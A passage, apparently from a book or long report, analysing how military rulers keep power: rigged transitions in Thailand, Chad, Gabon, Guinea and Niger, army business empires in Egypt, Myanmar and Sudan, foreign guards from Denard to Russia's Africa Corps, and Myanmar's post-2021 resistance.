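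In Thailand's March 2019 election, Pheu Thai, which the army had overthrown in 2014, won the most seats. In June, Prayuth Chan-ocha, who had led the coup, became prime minister again by 500 votes to 244. His votes came from 249 senators and 251 elected members, so he also had a bare majority in the House. But smaller parties had chosen sides knowing that he started with almost 250 votes from the Senate, and few politicians want to join the losing coalition.

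In 2023 Thailand's Senate blocked the election winner's candidate for prime minister. Move Forward, a reformist party, came first and formed a coalition with 312 seats, a majority of the House. Its leader, Pita Limjaroenrat, received 324 votes for prime minister, only 13 of them from senators, and fell 51 short.

But the senators could not install a general, because the parties linked to the coup leaders had won only 76 seats between them. Pheu Thai abandoned Move Forward and formed a government with those parties, and its candidate, Srettha Thavisin, became prime minister with the support of many senators. The Senate's power to vote on the prime minister expired in May 2024.

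### Chad, Gabon and Guinea, where coup leaders won elections

In Chad, Gabon and Guinea, the coup leader promised a return to civilian rule, held a referendum on a new constitution, and then won the presidential election himself. Niger's junta held neither a referendum nor an election.

| Country | Took power | New basic law | Presidential election | Coup leader's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chad | April 2021 | Referendum, December 2023 | May 2024 | 61% |
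| Gabon | August 2023 | Referendum, November 2024 | April 2025 | 95% |
| Guinea | September 2021 | Referendum, September 2025 | December 2025 | 87% |
| Niger | July 2023 | Charter without a vote, March 2025 | None | None |

Mahamat Déby had the most contested election of the three. He first announced an 18-month transition, but in October 2022 a national dialogue extended it by two years and allowed him to stand. Security forces killed dozens of people protesting against the extension. In February 2024 they killed Yaya Dillo, a leading opponent, during an assault on his party's headquarters. Succès Masra, an opposition leader whom Déby had made prime minister, was allowed to run and officially won about 19% of the vote. In 2025 a court sentenced Masra to 20 years in prison, and parliament lengthened the presidential term to seven years and removed term limits.

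Gabon's General Brice Oligui Nguema relied less on violence. Many people had celebrated the fall of the Bongo family, and he may well have won a fair vote, though almost certainly not with the 95% he officially received. The new constitution also helped him by barring candidates who were over 70 or had no Gabonese spouse.

Guinea's junta reversed its own promise not to run for office. Its 2021 transition charter barred everyone who held office during the transition, including the junta's leader, Colonel Mamadi Doumbouya, from standing in the elections that would end it. The 2025 constitution dropped this ban but required candidates to live in Guinea and be no older than 80. These rules excluded the best-known opposition leader, Cellou Dalein Diallo, who was in exile, and the overthrown president, Alpha Condé, who was over 80.

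The African Union's charter on democracy bars people who carry out a coup from standing in the elections that restore constitutional order. The union nevertheless lifted its sanctions on Gabon within weeks of Oligui's election victory. Other coup leaders could conclude that they can stay in power as long as they hold an election.

### Niger: five years without a vote

General Abdourahamane Tchiani avoided even that requirement. In February 2025 a national conference recommended a transition of at least five years. On 26 March he took office as president for five years under a new charter, which replaced the constitution and allows the term to change with the security situation. He also dissolved the political parties.

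Like an election, the conference let Tchiani reward supporters with a role and claim that the nation had been consulted, but without the risk of an embarrassing vote count. It did not give foreign governments an election result to recognise, but that mattered less to him than to Oligui, because Niger, Mali and Burkina Faso had left ECOWAS in January 2025 and were looking to Russia and other partners for support.

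Jihadist insurgencies may also explain why Niger, Mali and Burkina Faso haven't held elections, since they make voting difficult in large parts of all three countries. Gabon and Guinea face no comparable insurgency. But the three countries without elections also broke with ECOWAS, so the comparison can't show whether the insurgencies or the break matters more. Chad has held elections despite armed groups on several borders, which suggests that insecurity doesn't always prevent a ruler from organising a vote he expects to win.

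Tchiani's five years end in March 2030. If the insurgency continues, the charter gives him a legal ground to stay longer.

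## Military businesses and other income outside the budget

A ruler who wants to stay in power for years has to keep paying the people who guard him, even if donors cut him off or the public stops paying taxes. Rents, meaning income that a ruler or army receives without taxing the population, make this easier. Oil revenue is the best-known kind, but profits from army-owned companies, land-use fees and gold sales are also rents. A ruler can also use mining rights to pay foreign soldiers.

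Suppose a junta receives 60 a year in taxes and 40 in foreign aid, and paying its troops and closest supporters costs 35. If sanctions end the aid and a tax strike halves tax revenue, it has 30 left, which is too little to pay them even if it cuts all other spending. With another 20 a year from military-owned companies that sell cement and petrol, it can still pay them.

Army businesses also give officers a reason to defend military rule. An officer can expect almost any government to go on paying his salary, but a civilian government might take away his seat on a company's board. The businesses give the ruler himself less protection, because another general could replace him and leave the companies alone. Egypt's army let President Hosni Mubarak fall in February 2011, took power itself and kept its businesses. *Owners of the Republic* (Sayigh 2019) quotes the general in charge of the army's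 finances, who said in 2012 that anyone trying to put these ventures under civilian control "threatens Egypt's national security".

### Who owns what in Egypt

The Egyptian army has been in civilian business since at least the 1970s. According to Ynetnews' *The army that sells everything*, the state gave senior officers control of profitable businesses to keep them loyal after the 1979 peace treaty with Israel. Until 2011 the army had a protected but limited share of the economy, while businessmen close to Mubarak's son Gamal took much more. Military business expanded after General Abdel Fattah al-Sisi's 2013 coup, partly to sideline cronies of the old government, according to Carnegie Middle East Center (2020).

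The company counts in this table come from Sayigh's *Throwing Down the Gauntlet* (2022), and most of the rest comes from Sayigh's *Egypt’s Military Landlord Economy and its Limitations* (2026).

| Body | What it owns or runs |
|---|---|
| Ministry of Military Production | About 20 companies |
| Arab Organization for Industrialization | About 12 companies, under a body with the legal status of an international organisation |
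| Ministry of Defence, mainly its National Service Projects Organization | About 40 companies, some using conscript labour |
| Armed Forces Engineering Authority | Management of roads, housing and other public works |
| Armed Forces Land Projects Agency | Leases on city land and part of the company developing the new capital |
| Mustaqbal Misr ("Future of Egypt"), set up under the air force | Leases on reclaimed desert, wheat imports and rice exports |

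By 2026 the companies numbered roughly a hundred, more than twice as many as in 2013. Only about a quarter of them make anything for defence.

Many of these companies make no profit. In 2019–20 about a quarter of those under the Ministry of Military Production made a profit, a quarter lost money and the rest broke even. Sayigh concludes that the companies serve mainly to give senior officers posts and keep them loyal. A company that loses money can do this just as well if the treasury covers its losses.

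### How the contracts work

A 1998 law lets ministries, including the Ministry of Defence, award some contracts by "direct order", without competing bids. The president or cabinet can also classify a project as "national", which removes the need for a tender and gives the military agency in charge the powers of the local planning authorities. Military agencies managed about a quarter of publicly funded construction between 2013 and 2018.

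Private firms do most of the building. The military agency takes a management fee, which Sayigh's sources in government and business put at 5 to 35% of a project's budget. If the price of steel rises, the budget stays the same and the firms absorb the loss. They can't take a dispute to a civilian court.

The income goes to special funds that military agencies control, not to the treasury. Decrees from the 1950s exempted arms contracts from civilian audit and tax, and the armed forces have gradually stretched those exemptions to cover nearly everything they earn from civilians.

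The Ministry of Defence can raise money from land in a similar way. It can block civilian use of state land, and Sisi has designated most national highways as strategic military areas. The ministry can then charge tolls on these highways and fees for the billboards and petrol stations beside them.

### How large is the sector?

In 2016 Sisi and other officials put the army's share of Egypt's economy at 1 to 2% of national output, which would have been $3.3 billion to $6.6 billion. Sayigh thinks that range is close to the truth, and that public works since 2013 have added at most one percentage point. People often claim much higher shares of 25, 40 or even 60%.

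The estimates differ so much largely because they measure different things. Retired officers sit on the boards of many state companies, but those companies' profits don't belong to the army. The Ministry of Defence has power over state land, which covers more than nine-tenths of the country, but doesn't own it. Empty desert also has no clear market value until someone gets permission to build on it. Some estimates add up assets, while others add up a year's production.

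Sayigh's estimate still depends partly on numbers from officials whose accounts outsiders can't check, though he also gathered a good deal of evidence from company registers, the official gazette and interviews. Jadaliyya also describes the army as producing a fairly small share of output and not dominating any sector.

A small share of the economy can still buy a lot of loyalty when it is split among few people, as in a small winning coalition. If a tenth of the lower official figure went to 5,000 senior officers, each would get about $66,000 a year. The argument over percentages is therefore less important than it looks.

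The Egyptian system depends much more on outside money than the junta in the example does. The army earns fees on projects that the government funds largely by borrowing. Egypt received around $200 billion in loans, aid and politically motivated investment between 2013 and 2024, and Sayigh reports that debt payments take up 64% of state spending in the proposed 2026–27 budget. The military's income would probably survive a tax strike for a while, but not a long break with the Gulf states and foreign lenders.

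### What Egypt promised the IMF

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) is one of those lenders. Sisi endorsed selling shares in military companies in 2018, before the current IMF programme began, and in 2020 the Ministry of Defence and Egypt's sovereign wealth fund agreed to prepare ten companies for private buyers. Under the IMF loan of December 2022, the government also promised tax reporting and financial disclosure that would cover military companies.

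For years Egypt did little to reduce the role of state and military firms in the economy. In July 2025 the IMF reported limited progress, and these firms still had tax exemptions, prime land and cheap labour, according to TimesLIVE's *IMF says Egypt makes mixed reform progress, cites state dominance of economy* (2025). By December 2025 Egypt had listed five military companies for sale, as Zawya's *Egypt to close 4 divestment deals worth $1.5bln under SOP* reports.

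The first sale came in June 2026, when TAQA Arabia, a private energy company, bought 10% of the firm that runs 172 Wataniya petrol stations, with an option on another 15% when the firm joins the stock exchange. Al Jazeera's *استحواذ "طاقة عربية" على 10% من "وطنية"* quotes an economist who calls the deal a structural shift. That seems overstated, since TAQA Arabia bought a tenth of the operating company and the army owns the stations.

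The IMF's main target for asset sales also puts little pressure on the army, because Egypt can meet it entirely with civilian assets. The target is about $1.5 billion by the end of the programme. Egypt had raised about $526 million by July, four-fifths of it from a wind farm and the rest from stakes that the finance ministry held, according to EnterpriseAM's *Gov’t pushes to close out its IMF program before December* (2026). The government was counting on a bank and an insurer for most of the remainder.

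Sayigh thinks that unclear contracts, poor bookkeeping and missing land titles delay sales of military companies, but that the army's reluctance to give up the income may be a bigger obstacle. Opaque accounts make the companies politically useful but also hard to sell, because a buyer would want to inspect the books.

Sisi has meanwhile been moving business to Mustaqbal Misr ("Future of Egypt"), which has taken over land and fisheries that the National Service Projects Organization used to run. A law he drafted in July 2026 would put it under his direct control, exempt it from tax and let it set its own salaries. In November the government promised the IMF that state entities, "including the Future of Egypt", would compete on equal terms and accept oversight, according to The National's *IMF reaches deal with Egypt to unlock $2.3bn as loan programme nears* (2026). It's hard to see how Egypt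 could keep both that promise and the tax exemption. The IMF will lose most of its leverage when the programme ends on 15 December 2026.

### Myanmar's two conglomerates

Myanmar's army does business mainly through Myanmar Economic Holdings Limited (MEHL) and the Myanmar Economic Corporation (MEC). The fullest official investigation is *The economic interests of the Myanmar military* (2019), by the United Nations' Independent International Fact-Finding Mission on Myanmar. It identified 120 businesses owned by the two conglomerates and another 27 affiliated with them, according to Global Witness (2019). Christopher Sidoti, a member of the mission, called the numbers "the tip of the iceberg" (*UN Fact Finders Target Companies Selling Weapons to Myanmar Military*).

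The mission said that senior commanders, including the commander-in-chief, Min Aung Hlaing, owned and influenced both conglomerates, according to UN News' *Myanmar companies bankroll ‘brutal operations’ of military*. However, MEC belongs to the defence ministry, while MEHL has shareholders. Amnesty International's *Military Ltd* (2020), which used leaked company records, counted 381,636 individual shareholders, all serving or retired soldiers, and 1,803 institutional ones, mostly military units. Min Aung Hlaing held only 5,000 shares in 2010–11, and his power over MEHL came from his rank.

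MEHL paid about 107 billion kyat in dividends between 1990 and 2011. Amnesty converted this to $18 billion at the official exchange rate, but at the 2011 market rate of roughly 800 kyat to the dollar, it was worth about $130 million. Military units received around 95 billion kyat. The remaining 12 billion comes to about 31,000 kyat per individual shareholder over two decades, or roughly $40. The dividends can't have been a strong reason for loyalty for most soldiers, but they mattered more to commanders, who controlled their units' money and owed their commands to the army's leadership.

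The UN mission recommended targeted sanctions on both conglomerates, with care for the effect on civilians (Burma Campaign UK (2019)). Western governments acted only after Min Aung Hlaing's coup of February 2021. The United States sanctioned MEHL and MEC in March, and Britain and the European Union did the same by the end of April.

Foreign partners also left, some under public pressure before any sanctions applied. The Japanese brewer Kirin announced days after the coup that it would end its joint venture with MEHL. Two years later it sold its 51% stake back to the venture, leaving MEHL in full control. Such withdrawals deprive the army of investment and expertise, but can also increase its share of the business.

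The army's purchases are a better measure of the effect. Tom Andrews, the UN's special rapporteur on Myanmar, found that its purchases of weapons and related supplies through the formal banking system fell from $377 million in the year to March 2023 to $253 million the following year. Purchases through Singapore dropped by about 90% after its government investigated the trade, while those through Thailand doubled. Pressure on banks and suppliers therefore seems to have worked better than the sanctions on the conglomerates, though some of the trade moved elsewhere. In any case, much of the government's foreign currency came from natural gas, which is sold by a state company outside both conglomerates.

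### Military budgets and oil

New military rulers can also take money through the ordinary budget. Gassebner and colleagues cite Gabriel Leon's (2014) finding that coups raise military spending, especially when they succeed. They also point to related work by Vincenzo Bove and Roberto Nisticò from the same year. Spending may rise more after a successful coup because officers then control the budget, while a failed coup may frighten the old ruler into buying loyalty. Published budgets probably omit part of the increase wherever the army has special funds like Egypt's.

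Unlike company profits, oil money usually reaches the state through a few large payments, so whoever runs the treasury can decide which officers benefit. Matthew Fails, in *Oil income and the personalization of autocratic politics* (2020), finds that dictators with more oil income tend to score higher on the personalization index of Geddes and colleagues. Causation could partly run the other way, because a ruler who has already subdued his partners can more easily take over the oil industry.

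Profits that a commander earns for himself should have the opposite effect, since the ruler can't stop his pay.

### Sudan: a coup partner with his own gold

Omar al-Bashir created such a commander in Sudan. In 2013 his government formed the Rapid Support Forces (RSF) from militias that had fought for it in Darfur. The RSF gave Bashir a counterweight to the regular army. Its leader, Mohamed Hamdan Dagalo, known as Hemedti, seized the Jebel Amer gold mines in North Darfur from a rival militia leader in 2017.

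Hemedti's family owned Al Junaid, a gold trading company. Reuters reported in 2019 that the company had sent about $30 million of gold to Dubai in four weeks at the end of 2018. His Rapid Support Forces also earned money by sending fighters to Yemen for Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. When protesters filled the centre of Khartoum in April 2019, Hemedti joined the army in removing Bashir. He then claimed to have put more than $1 billion into Sudan's central bank, so the state was apparently relying on one of its commanders for cash.

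Hemedti became deputy to the army commander, General Abdel Fattah al-Burhan, in a council that shared power with civilians. The army had its own business empire, and the civilian prime minister, Abdalla Hamdok, wanted to bring security companies under the finance ministry. In October 2021 Burhan and Hemedti overthrew his government. Protecting their businesses was probably one of several motives, along with fear of prosecution for past killings.

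With the civilians gone, the two generals had less reason to cooperate. A draft settlement of December 2022 required the RSF to merge into the army. The army wanted this within two years, and Hemedti wanted ten. They also disagreed about who would command the RSF in the meantime.

Gold makes this kind of commitment problem harder to solve. Suppose a commander with his own income from gold has a 40% chance of winning a war for control of the state, which he values at 100, and that he loses 15 by fighting whether or not he wins. War is then worth 25 to him. If merging his force is worth 60 when the army keeps its promises and nothing when it breaks them, he will merge only if he thinks the army is more than 42% likely to keep them. Without the gold, his chance of winning might be 20%. War would then be worth only 5, and he would merge even if he thought the army was only 10% likely to keep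 its promises.

Ten more years of gold exports would have let Hemedti buy more weapons and recruit more men, so the army had its own reason to hurry. Fighting began in Khartoum on 15 April 2023, eighteen months after the joint coup, and became a civil war.

Gold was one of several causes. Hemedti also had foreign backers, and many army officers had never accepted a militia leader as their equal. But his independent income let him survive the usual response to a partner who has become too powerful, which is to cut off his pay and wait for his men to leave.

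Egypt's and Myanmar's military businesses have not split their armies in this way. In Myanmar, units across the country hold shares in the same company, so their commanders all lose if it fails. Egypt's agencies compete for land and contracts, but Colonel Bahaa el-Ghannam, the air force pilot who runs Mustaqbal Misr, has no army of his own.

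## Foreign fighters as guards for military rulers

A ruler who distrusts every commander in his own country can hire guards from abroad. Like a local general, a foreign commander has armed men beside the palace, but he has no clan or old classmates to support him, and few people would obey him as president. His promise not to seize power is therefore easier to believe.

Foreign guards don't share the army's grievances, such as losing friends at a badly supplied outpost, and they won't have to live among the families of any soldiers they shoot. Nathaniel Powell, a West Africa analyst quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Russia cements its role as Africa junta protector* (2026), says plotters may think foreign guards are stronger than national units.

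Foreign guards can fly home if the ruler falls, so they have less reason to fight to the end than local guards who expect prison. They can also raise their price as the ruler comes to depend on them. Suppose a ruler values another year in office at 100, and foreign guards cut his risk of losing power from 30% to 10%. They are worth up to 20 to him. If he then neglects his own army, or angers it by having foreigners fire on its soldiers, his risk without the guards might rise to 60%. The guards are then worth up to 50, and whoever supplies them can charge more. Foreign guards can also make deals with his rivals, as a French mercenary did in the Comoros.

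### Bob Denard in the Comoros

The Comoros, a group of islands in the Indian Ocean, declared independence from France in July 1975. A coup removed the first president, Ahmed Abdallah, within a month, and Bob Denard helped the new rulers capture him. Abdallah later hired Denard to reverse the coup. In May 1978 Denard landed at night with about fifty men and overthrew President Ali Soilih. Guards shot Soilih dead two weeks later, officially while he was trying to escape.

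Denard couldn't become president. Other African governments objected so strongly to his presence that they expelled the Comorian delegation from a meeting of the Organisation of African Unity that July. Instead, he ran Abdallah's presidential guard, which had several hundred Comorians under European officers. South Africa, which used the islands to evade sanctions, paid for the guard, so its men didn't depend on Abdallah for their wages.

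The guard defeated several plots, and Abdallah stayed in power for eleven years. By late 1989 France and South Africa wanted Denard out, and Abdallah was preparing to give up the guard. On the night of 26 November someone shot Abdallah dead in his office while Denard was in the room. Denard denied responsibility, and a French court acquitted him of the murder in 1999. After the killing, Denard's men disarmed the regular army and controlled the islands until French troops arrived in December. Denard came back with about thirty men in September 1995 and overthrew another president, Said Mohamed Djohar, before French forces captured him.

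Even if a foreign commander cannot rule, he may still be able to decide who does. Dismissing him is also dangerous because, like a local general facing a purge, he may strike first.

### From Wagner to Africa Corps

The best-known foreign guards of recent years came from Wagner, a Russian company run by the businessman Yevgeny Prigozhin. Russian law doesn't recognise private military companies and makes mercenary work a crime, which for years helped Moscow deny responsibility for what Wagner did. Wagner went to the Central African Republic in 2018 and to Mali at the end of 2021. In June 2023 Prigozhin sent his fighters towards Moscow in a mutiny against Russia's military leadership, and two months later he died in a plane crash.

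Russia's Defence Ministry then took over much of the African business through a new force, Africa Corps, which it controls directly. Africa Corps replaced Wagner in Mali in June 2025, according to Pan-African News Wire's *Mali’s Army Says it Has Taken Kidal from Tuareg Rebels* (2026). Wagner still has around 1,000 fighters in the Central African Republic.

An African ruler now bargains with a state instead of a contractor. An Africa Corps officer is probably less free than Denard was to change sides on his own. But Moscow can move the force elsewhere, or give up a client in return for something it wants more.

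The Los Angeles Times reports estimates of 1,700 to 2,000 Russian fighters across Mali, Burkina Faso and Niger. Mali pays about $10 million a month for the Russian presence, according to an Associated Press investigation cited in Centrum.cz's *Kreml a malijská junta slaví dobytí Kidalu, kde nepadl ani výstřel* (2026). Even if all 2,000 fighters were in Mali, that would be about $5,000 a month each, though the price may also cover equipment. Russia also gets mining rights, including gold concessions in Burkina Faso and uranium in Niger, according to a researcher cited in UA.News' *Russia has up to 6,000 troops stationed in eight African countries*.

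Africa Corps protects bases and leaders, supplies air power and fights alongside local troops. Wassim Nasr of the Soufan Center, a New York research group, thinks its first priority is keeping regimes in power, with fighting jihadists second.

### Niger, 28–29 August 2026

On the night of 28 August 2026, soldiers seized Base 101, the military airbase beside Niamey's international airport. Most belonged to special forces that fight jihadists near the borders with Mali and Burkina Faso, according to RFI's *Niger* (2026). State television blamed the special reconnaissance battalion (BSR-COS). The junta had created this elite unit after the 2023 coup, as Deutsche Welle's *Niger* (2026) notes.

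Many of the mutineers had served in Tillabéri, the deadliest front in the central Sahel in 2025, or in neighbouring Dosso. About a week before the mutiny, an attack in Dosso reportedly killed at least 18 soldiers. Anger over such losses is the most likely motive, but that explanation comes largely from analysts and diplomats.

The presidential guard drove the mutineers back near the palace, but at the airbase they outnumbered it. Nasr says in Associated Press' *Inside 24-hour mutiny that threatened Niger's ruling junta, how Russian forces intervened* (2026) that nobody clearly had control until Russia's Africa Corps joined the fight. Three people told Reuters that the Russians had played a key role. One said that their exploding drones killed some mutineers, and another said that at least one drone strike helped force a surrender (The Straits Times' *Niger, with Russia's help, regains control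 of key airbase after soldiers mutiny*). Nasr also told Associated Press that foreign troops find it easier than local ones to crush a revolt without restraint.

The mutineers had also expected other army units to join them, but none did, so they might have lost even without Russian help. The battle would probably have lasted longer, though, and given undecided units more time to choose a side.

The junta and Russia had opposite reasons to distort what happened. Niger's Defence Ministry at first described a breach of discipline, and the defence minister, General Salifou Mody, later called it a limited mutiny. That account is hard to reconcile with the attacks on the palace and the state broadcaster. Russia's ambassador, Viktor Voropayev, credited Africa Corps with neutralising the mutineers and said that the base's commanders had asked for help. Independent sources agree with him that Russia's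 role was important.

Other claims are much less well supported. Voropayev also said that armed men had tried to enter a hotel where Russian diplomats were staying, and suggested, without offering proof, that foreigners might have directed the revolt. According to The Insider's *МИД РФ*, a former Nigerien diplomat told The New York Times that the mutineers had held Russian soldiers hostage, but neither government confirmed this. If he was right, the Russians were partly rescuing their own men. In any case, their headquarters was at the airport, so they had a reason to fight there that they might not have elsewhere.

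The arrests continued for weeks. Hamid Ngadé, an opponent of the junta, told Deutsche Welle in September that the authorities had detained about forty officers and non-commissioned officers, including the alleged leader, Major Maïhati. On 11 September Tchiani dismissed the chief of staff, General Moussa Salaou Barmou, one of his main partners since the 2023 coup. The news site Africa Intelligence reported that Barmou was under house arrest.

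Barmou's dismissal may have been a punishment or a concession to frontline troops. In 2025 a junior officer openly confronted him over the conduct of the war and the troops' lack of resources, according to allAfrica. His successor, General Mamane Sani Kiaou, had commanded operations in Tillabéri and had just toured the main garrisons to calm the soldiers.

Civilians were easier to detain. Gendarmes arrested Kalla Moutari, a former defence minister, three days after the mutiny, and more than two months later he had not seen a judge, according to allAfrica's *Niger* (2026). The journalist Moussa Kaka disappeared on 31 August. Niger's justice minister admitted on 25 September that the state was holding him but did not say where or on what charge, according to Human Rights Watch's *Niger* (2026). The government has not publicly linked either man to the mutiny.

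Tchiani has meanwhile found a second protector. Algeria sent four fighter jets to Niamey on 30 August, and its first ground troops reached Arlit, in the north, on 30 October (Defence24's *Algeria sends troops to Niger. What about Russia?* (2026)). An Algerian senator said the troops would guard economic installations and not fight a war in Niger (La Nouvelle Tribune's *Niger : après quatre Su-30 en août, Alger déploie des unités militaires* (2026)). A second protector should make it harder for Russia to demand more in return for its protection. But Arlit is about 800 kilometres from the palace, so those troops would be of little use against another sudden revolt in the capital.

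### Mali since 25 April 2026

In Mali, Africa Corps has helped keep the junta in power but has not secured the country. On 25 April 2026, the al-Qaeda-linked group JNIM and Tuareg separatists of the Azawad Liberation Front (FLA) attacked towns and bases across Mali. They killed Defence Minister Sadio Camara and struck near the airport of the capital, Bamako. By the next day, they controlled the northern city of Kidal.

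According to Centrum.cz, Africa Corps confirmed that it had withdrawn from Kidal, and Algeria mediated its departure. This was an ordinary retreat if Goïta had approved it, but if the Russians negotiated only for themselves, it was the kind of separate deal that makes foreign guards risky. Either way, the Russians could leave because Kidal, though very important to the junta, mattered much less to them.

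The Russians stayed in Mali and helped the junta survive the wider offensive, but the army kept losing men. On 10 September JNIM overran the Dioura camp in central Mali. AFP's sources counted at least 100 Malian soldiers and five Africa Corps members among the dead, according to *Mali : Dioura, Sévaré, Kidal… les armes russes ne suffisent plus* (2026). Four days later JNIM attacked the airport at Sévaré, where Africa Corps had men.

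The army and its Russian allies returned to Kidal on 6 October. The government credited "intense air-ground neutralization operations", but the FLA had announced its withdrawal hours earlier. A Malian officer confirmed that the convoy of about 120 vehicles met no resistance, according to allAfrica's *Malian Army Retakes Strategic City of Kidal After Tuareg Separatists Withdraw* (2026). The FLA said it left because of air strikes, so Russian air power probably mattered even though there was no battle in the city.

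The victory was modest. One man who left the day before told AFP that fewer than a hundred civilians had remained in Kidal for some time. The FLA kept its fighters and weapons, and the new garrison depends on about 400 kilometres of desert road from Gao. The town had now changed hands three times in less than three years.

Guarding a palace takes far fewer fighters than holding a country. The guards know which buildings they must protect, and a few hundred men with drones can concentrate there within hours. In the countryside, the attackers choose where to strike. Mali covers about 1.24 million square kilometres, so even 2,000 Russian fighters would average only one per 620 square kilometres.

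Aircraft can cover more ground but can't police a town, and mistaken strikes may create new enemies. The conflict monitor ACLED recorded 49 air strikes by Malian forces and Africa Corps between April and August 2026 (cited in Human Rights Watch, 2026). The strikes killed 89 civilians, about twice as many as in the same months of 2025.

### Fewer coups, or fewer successful ones?

The cases give better evidence that foreign guards defeat coups than that they prevent attempts. Plotters kept trying in the Comoros while Denard's men protected Abdallah. Niger's mutineers attacked the base where Africa Corps had its headquarters. De Bruin likewise found that rival forces in general made coup attempts less likely to succeed but no less common.

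A few failed attempts aren't enough to settle the question, though, because rulers hire foreigners when they already feel threatened, and nobody can count the officers the Russians deterred.

The effect may depend on who is plotting. The officer in the earlier example, who valued a successful coup at 10, a failed one at −20 and loyalty at 0, would join only if the chance of success was above two thirds. If foreign guards cut the coup's chance of success from 75% to 50%, they deter him. A captain at the front may expect loyalty to get him killed, so suppose he values it at −6. He would join at any chance above about 47%, so the same guards would not deter him.

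Foreign guards can therefore deter a comfortable general but still leave a ruler vulnerable to his front-line troops. They could increase that danger if they lead him to neglect the front. If the captain's position worsened from −6 to −11, he would join at a 30% chance of success.

Niger's soldiers now know that the Russians will fire on them, which they could only guess before August 2026. This should discourage some future plotters and anger others. It also gives plotters a reason to approach Moscow before a coup, since a new ruler could offer Russia the same bases and mining rights as the old one.

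## Myanmar since the 2021 coup

Min Aung Hlaing, the general who led Myanmar's coup of 1 February 2021, has stayed in power without foreign guards. He has faced a mass strike by officials, a civil war and the loss of a regional army headquarters. His own officers are not known to have tried to overthrow him. He became president in April 2026.

### What the army already had

Myanmar's army began with advantages that most juntas spend years trying to gain. The 2008 constitution, which it wrote, gives it a quarter of the seats in parliament, enough to block any major amendment, and permanent control of the ministries of defence, home affairs and border affairs. Its conglomerates, MEHL and MEC, gave it an income of its own. It also had a cohesive officer corps. The Irrawaddy (2023) notes that, despite purges and signs of dissent since the army first took power in 1962, soldiers of every rank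 have ultimately carried out their orders.

The army could not control how people voted. Because a quarter of all seats were reserved for it, a friendly party needed to win only about a third of the elected seats for a joint majority. According to *War by other means* (Michaels, 2026), the generals apparently assumed that any party they backed would manage this. Instead, Aung San Suu Kyi's National League for Democracy (NLD) beat their Union Solidarity and Development Party (USDP) in 2015, winning nearly 80% of the available seats, and won another landslide in November 2020.

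Sharing power with the NLD suited the army quite well. The NLD took the blame for the economy, and in 2019 Aung San Suu Kyi went to The Hague to defend Myanmar over the army's 2017 campaign against the Rohingya, a mainly Muslim minority. The arrangement suited Min Aung Hlaing less. He was nearing the mandatory retirement age, and according to the East-West Center, Aung San Suu Kyi was unwilling to raise it. He also seems to have wanted the presidency for years. He therefore risked the army's comfortable position by staging the coup, partly to further his own career.

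### The Civil Disobedience Movement

The day after the coup, doctors and other staff at Mandalay General Hospital announced they would not work for the new regime. Most civil servants kept working at first, but staff at nearly 100 government hospitals did not go to work, according to Frontier Myanmar's *Teachers, students join anti-coup campaign as hospital staff stop work* (2021). Three weeks later, public hospitals were deserted, government offices were dark and trains had stopped, as The Jakarta Post's *Myanmar’s civil servant strikes start to bite* (2021) reports. Bank staff also walked out, and by May state schools were beginning to collapse, according to The Star's *100 days in power, Myanmar junta holds pretense of control* (2021). Officials had kept working after the 1988 coup, much as Weber would have predicted, so the generals had some reason to expect the same in 2021.

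Estimates of the number of strikers range from about 350,000 to nearly half a million, out of roughly a million civil servants. The National Unity Government of Myanmar's *Myanmar’s Civil Disobedience Movement* (2021) claims 417,060. Lawmakers ousted by the army formed this rival government (the NUG) in April 2021, so it had an interest in reporting a high figure. The Independent Research Network's *Myanmar’s Civil Disobedience Movement* (2022), based on more than 40 interviews, says that nearly half of all civil servants joined at the peak and that more than 150,000 later went back.

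If 417,060 people had joined the strike and 150,000 had returned to work, about 267,000 would have still been on strike, but the NUG had around 350,000 strikers on its register in September 2022. Either the register included people who had quietly gone back to work, or the count of returners was too high.

Some strikers refused selectively, as Shipov had done at Russia's State Bank. Doctors treated patients in charity clinics. Electricity workers kept the power on but ignored orders to collect bills, according to the National Unity Government of Myanmar. International Business Times' *They are wicked* reports that six months after the coup, the junta still lacked the staff to manage utilities, issue bills and collect taxes.

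The army dismissed more than 130,000 teachers, over a third of the total, and charged many strikers under a law that carries up to three years in prison. *Myanmar* (Diamond, 2021) reports that the army also evicted strikers from public housing. By August 2022 the army had arrested around 600 health workers. State media had promised a year earlier that people who returned would escape punishment, but many strikers didn't believe this because the arrests continued. By June 2022 the junta had reappointed only about 3,000 teachers.

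Services came back unevenly, so their return is hard to date. In July 2021, during a wave of COVID-19, Min Aung Hlaing ordered hospitals to hire doctors and nurses on contract, and the banks could still barely operate later that year, according to The Irrawaddy. Offices refilled gradually over the following year as strikers ran out of money.

The strike crippled the administration, but the junta survived it. Few senior officials joined, so the ministries kept many of their most experienced people. The NUG could not afford to support everyone who had walked out. Most importantly, nearly all the soldiers stayed. By late 2021, fewer than 2,000 soldiers and police had joined the movement.

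### From protest to civil war

Hundreds of thousands of people demonstrated in February and March 2021. The army fired on them with automatic rifles, machine guns and rocket-propelled grenades, and by the end of March large protests were no longer possible. By mid-August a Burmese human rights group, the Assistance Association for Political Prisoners, had counted 998 civilians killed.

The shootings cleared the streets, but they probably convinced many protesters that peaceful opposition was no safer than fighting. Some joined forces with the ethnic armed groups near the borders, and others formed militias in their own villages. In September 2021 the NUG declared a "people's defensive war" and tried to unite the militias as the People's Defence Forces.

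The revolt reached the dry zone, the mostly Buddhist centre of the country, where the army had long recruited. The army burned villages and bombed civilians there. In April 2023 it killed more than 160 people in one attack on Pazigyi, in Sagaing Region, according to E-International Relations. By then the army's administration had shrunk mainly to the towns and central Myanmar.

On 27 October 2023, three ethnic armies launched a joint offensive, Operation 1027, in northern Shan State, near China. They overran more than 200 outposts in 90 days. Hundreds of soldiers surrendered at Laukkai in January 2024, and the junta detained the six brigadier-generals who had handed over the town, according to the South China Morning Post's *3 years after Myanmar’s coup, is the clock finally running out*. RSIS (2024) estimates that more than 4,000 soldiers had defected or surrendered by mid-February.

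In July 2024 resistance fighters came within about 20 kilometres of Mandalay, the country's second-largest city, according to the Crisis Group briefing *Myanmar's New Administration* (2026). In August one of the three armies, the Myanmar National Democratic Alliance Army (MNDAA), captured Lashio, where the military's Northeastern Command had its headquarters.

### Why no counter-coup followed

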